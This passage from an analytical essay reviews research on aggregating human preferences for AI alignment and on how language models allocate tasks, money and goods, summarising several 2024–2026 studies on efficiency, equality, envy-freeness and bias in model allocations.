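In the kidney and food data, participants mostly agreed on which features should count in someone's favor but disagreed on how much. The figures measure how well the decisions match what the participants want, not how much the patients or food recipients benefit, so a year of a patient's life counts only as much as the participants care about it.

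Whether preventing exaggeration is worth these losses depends on who takes part. The food data came from 19 people involved with a charity, who made 45 choices each. With so few participants, a charity could ask people to explain unusual answers and keep the information about how strongly they feel. A public service would have more reason to discard that information if its clients could gain hours of care by exaggerating.

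A minimum for each participant would protect people like Ben more directly. In the data on chatbot answers from 2,387 people, some participants did worse than if the model had chosen at random. This happened under RLHF, under the rule that followed a random participant, and even when the designer maximized total utility. Guaranteeing that nobody did worse than random lowered the average, and a small number of people accounted for most of the drop. But setting the minimum requires knowing how strongly each person feels, so people would again have a reason to exaggerate.

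### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

All of these methods try to satisfy people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that aim in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that a utility function may hide conflicts between values that people can't trade off against each other. They would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards.

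This seems a better description of how people judge professionals. Nobody asks a pharmacist to check whether most customers would rather skip the warnings. A standard that required the warnings would protect Ben even if he were outvoted, and it would exclude Gus's wish to see Ben humiliated without a special rule about which preferences count.

Social choice theorists can reply that people disagree about standards too. If half of an agency's clients want to help the neediest first and the other half want to help those who will improve most, the agency needs a way to decide. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that social choice theory can help developers decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. The reply is convincing about the need for a way to decide, since negotiation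 also needs rules for what happens when it fails. But it doesn't show that developers should combine people's reactions to individual answers instead of their views about standards.

Both standards still compare people's welfare, but clients can read and dispute a published standard much more easily than scores inside a model.

### Language models as allocators

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 language models distribute tasks among 12 recipients, one task at a time. The recipients were smaller language models of varying ability, and the tasks were questions in mathematics and general knowledge. Each task represented a chance to work, so the study measured a recipient's welfare by the number of tasks it received.

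Efficiency was the number of tasks completed relative to their cost, which depended on how much text the recipients wrote. Equality was 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so a value of 1 meant that every recipient got the same number of tasks. The combined score was the product of the two. The table shows three of the models and three simple rules. Because its figures are averages, multiplying efficiency by equality doesn't give exactly the combined score shown.

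| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the highest-scoring model | 0.59 | 54 | 30.1 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS, the most efficient model | 0.45 | 69 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5, the lowest-scoring model | 0.42 | 44 | 18.0 |
| Choose recipients at random | 0.82 | 34 | 27.6 |
| Favor recipients with the fewest tasks so far | 0.96 | 39 | 36.5 |
| Favor recipients with the best results so far | 0.25 | 122 | 31.2 |

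Fifteen of the 20 models scored worse than random choice. Two rules each beat every model: one favored the recipients with the fewest tasks, and the other favored those with the best results.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a "strong default utilitarian orientation", but their results only weakly support this. All the models divided the tasks less equally than random choice did, yet even the most efficient one reached only 57% of the efficiency of the rule that favored the best results. Giving up equality for so little efficiency is better described as poor allocation than as utilitarianism. The efficiency measure also tracks what the recipients produce, not how well off they are. If welfare is the number of tasks received, moving a task from one recipient to another leaves total welfare the same, so a utilitarian would have no reason to favor the most capable recipients.

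The models were also at a disadvantage, because they started with a public rating of each recipient's general ability and saw only the three most recent turns of the history, while the rule used everyone's results. Models that ranked highly as chatbots tended to rely on the initial ratings even when the results didn't support them. The combined score also involves a value judgement, because it treats a 10% loss of equality as being as bad as a 10% loss of efficiency.

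Small changes to the instructions altered how the models divided the tasks. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of explanation, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Threatening models with penalties for inequality raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by about 6 points. With Claude Sonnet 4, the threat raised equality by 0.23 and lowered efficiency by about 18 points. An agency that edited the prompt to save money on a model's output could also change how the model weighed its clients.

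### Equal shares and envy

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared four models' answers with those people had given to the same questions in an earlier study. Each question listed how much several individuals valued some items and asked for the fairest way to divide them.

In one question, three items and 5 units of money went to three people, here called Ana, Ben and Cara. Suppose Ana and Cara each get an item they value at 45, and Ben gets one he values at 40. Giving the money to Ben makes each person's share worth 45 to them, but Cara would rather have Ana's item, which she values at 50. Giving the money to Cara instead raises her share to 50 and removes her envy, but leaves Ana with 45 and Ben with 40. In the earlier study, 55.1% of people chose the equal division and 12.7% chose the envy-free one. GPT-4o chose the equal division in 8% of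 its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never chose it. Only Gemini chose the envy-free division, in 4% of its answers.

In another question, 32.6% of people chose the only perfectly equal division, while GPT-4o chose it in one of 100 answers and the other models never did. The people who chose equality were treating a point as worth the same to everyone, which envy-freeness doesn't require. In questions without money, the models gave envy-free answers more readily than equal ones.

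When Hosseini and Khanna offered the models a menu of divisions instead of asking them to propose one, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in every question, and Claude usually picked it too. Gemini and Llama almost never did. The models' explanations suggest that they often gave out the items one by one to whoever valued them most, which seldom leads to equality. GPT-4o and Claude may simply have found equal divisions hard to work out, so the divisions the models proposed don't show that they objected to comparing welfare on principle. A designer who wants equality should therefore have ordinary software calculate the options before asking a model to choose.

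### Tests of newer models

Newer models have replaced those in both 2025 studies, so the exact percentages may no longer apply. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including the more recent GPT-5.6-Terra, on the same cases as 150 people. Each participant played one of four pirates dividing ten items and judged their own share. In one case, a pirate's share was worth $73 to them out of a total of $236, which is more than the proportional share of $59, a quarter of the total.

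The models were harder to satisfy than people. When participants could see only their own share, and it was proportional or a little less, people found it acceptable 80% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 33%. When they could see everyone's shares, the figures were 86% for people and 19% for GPT-5.6-Terra. Most of the models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did and other divisions less often. When a trade that left both sides at least as well off was possible, all of the models made one over 80% of the time, and people less than half the time. Many people gave up value to benefit somebody else, but most of the models never did.

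If a model applied these strict standards when negotiating for a client, it might hold out for an envy-free division, which often doesn't exist, and reject a compromise the client would have accepted. But the results don't show how GPT-5.6-Terra would behave as an allocator, because judging one's own share is different from dividing things among others.

Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the standard they used depended largely on the question. The models usually judged whether a share was acceptable by comparing it with a quarter of the total or with other people's shares, but they decided whether to swap mostly by considering what they would gain. Training two models on the human answers didn't make them reliably more like people. One mostly learned to give the most common answer, and the other got much worse at deciding whether to swap.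 A single typical answer would also be a poor substitute for people's judgements, because people disagreed most about the cases where a decision aid would be most useful.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, by having them divide $10,000 among people asking for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the requests differed only in the requesters' names, the models overwhelmingly split the money equally. When the stories varied too, which made the test harder to recognize, the gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. An agency that checked for bias only by changing names could therefore miss most of it.

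The format of the task also mattered. The models tended to favor ethnic minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but disadvantaged some minority groups when they ranked requests side by side. An agency would have to test the format it planned to use.

How people came to need help affected the models' allocations much more than race or gender did. Someone who couldn't pay the rent because they had been laid off got more than someone who had quit or lost a job through drinking. Surveys find the same pattern in public judgements about who deserves welfare. Lukk leaves open whether models should copy those judgements or overcome them. A developer who wanted a model to ignore fault would have to test whether it did. Otherwise, Ben might lose hours over the helmet without anyone having decided that he should.
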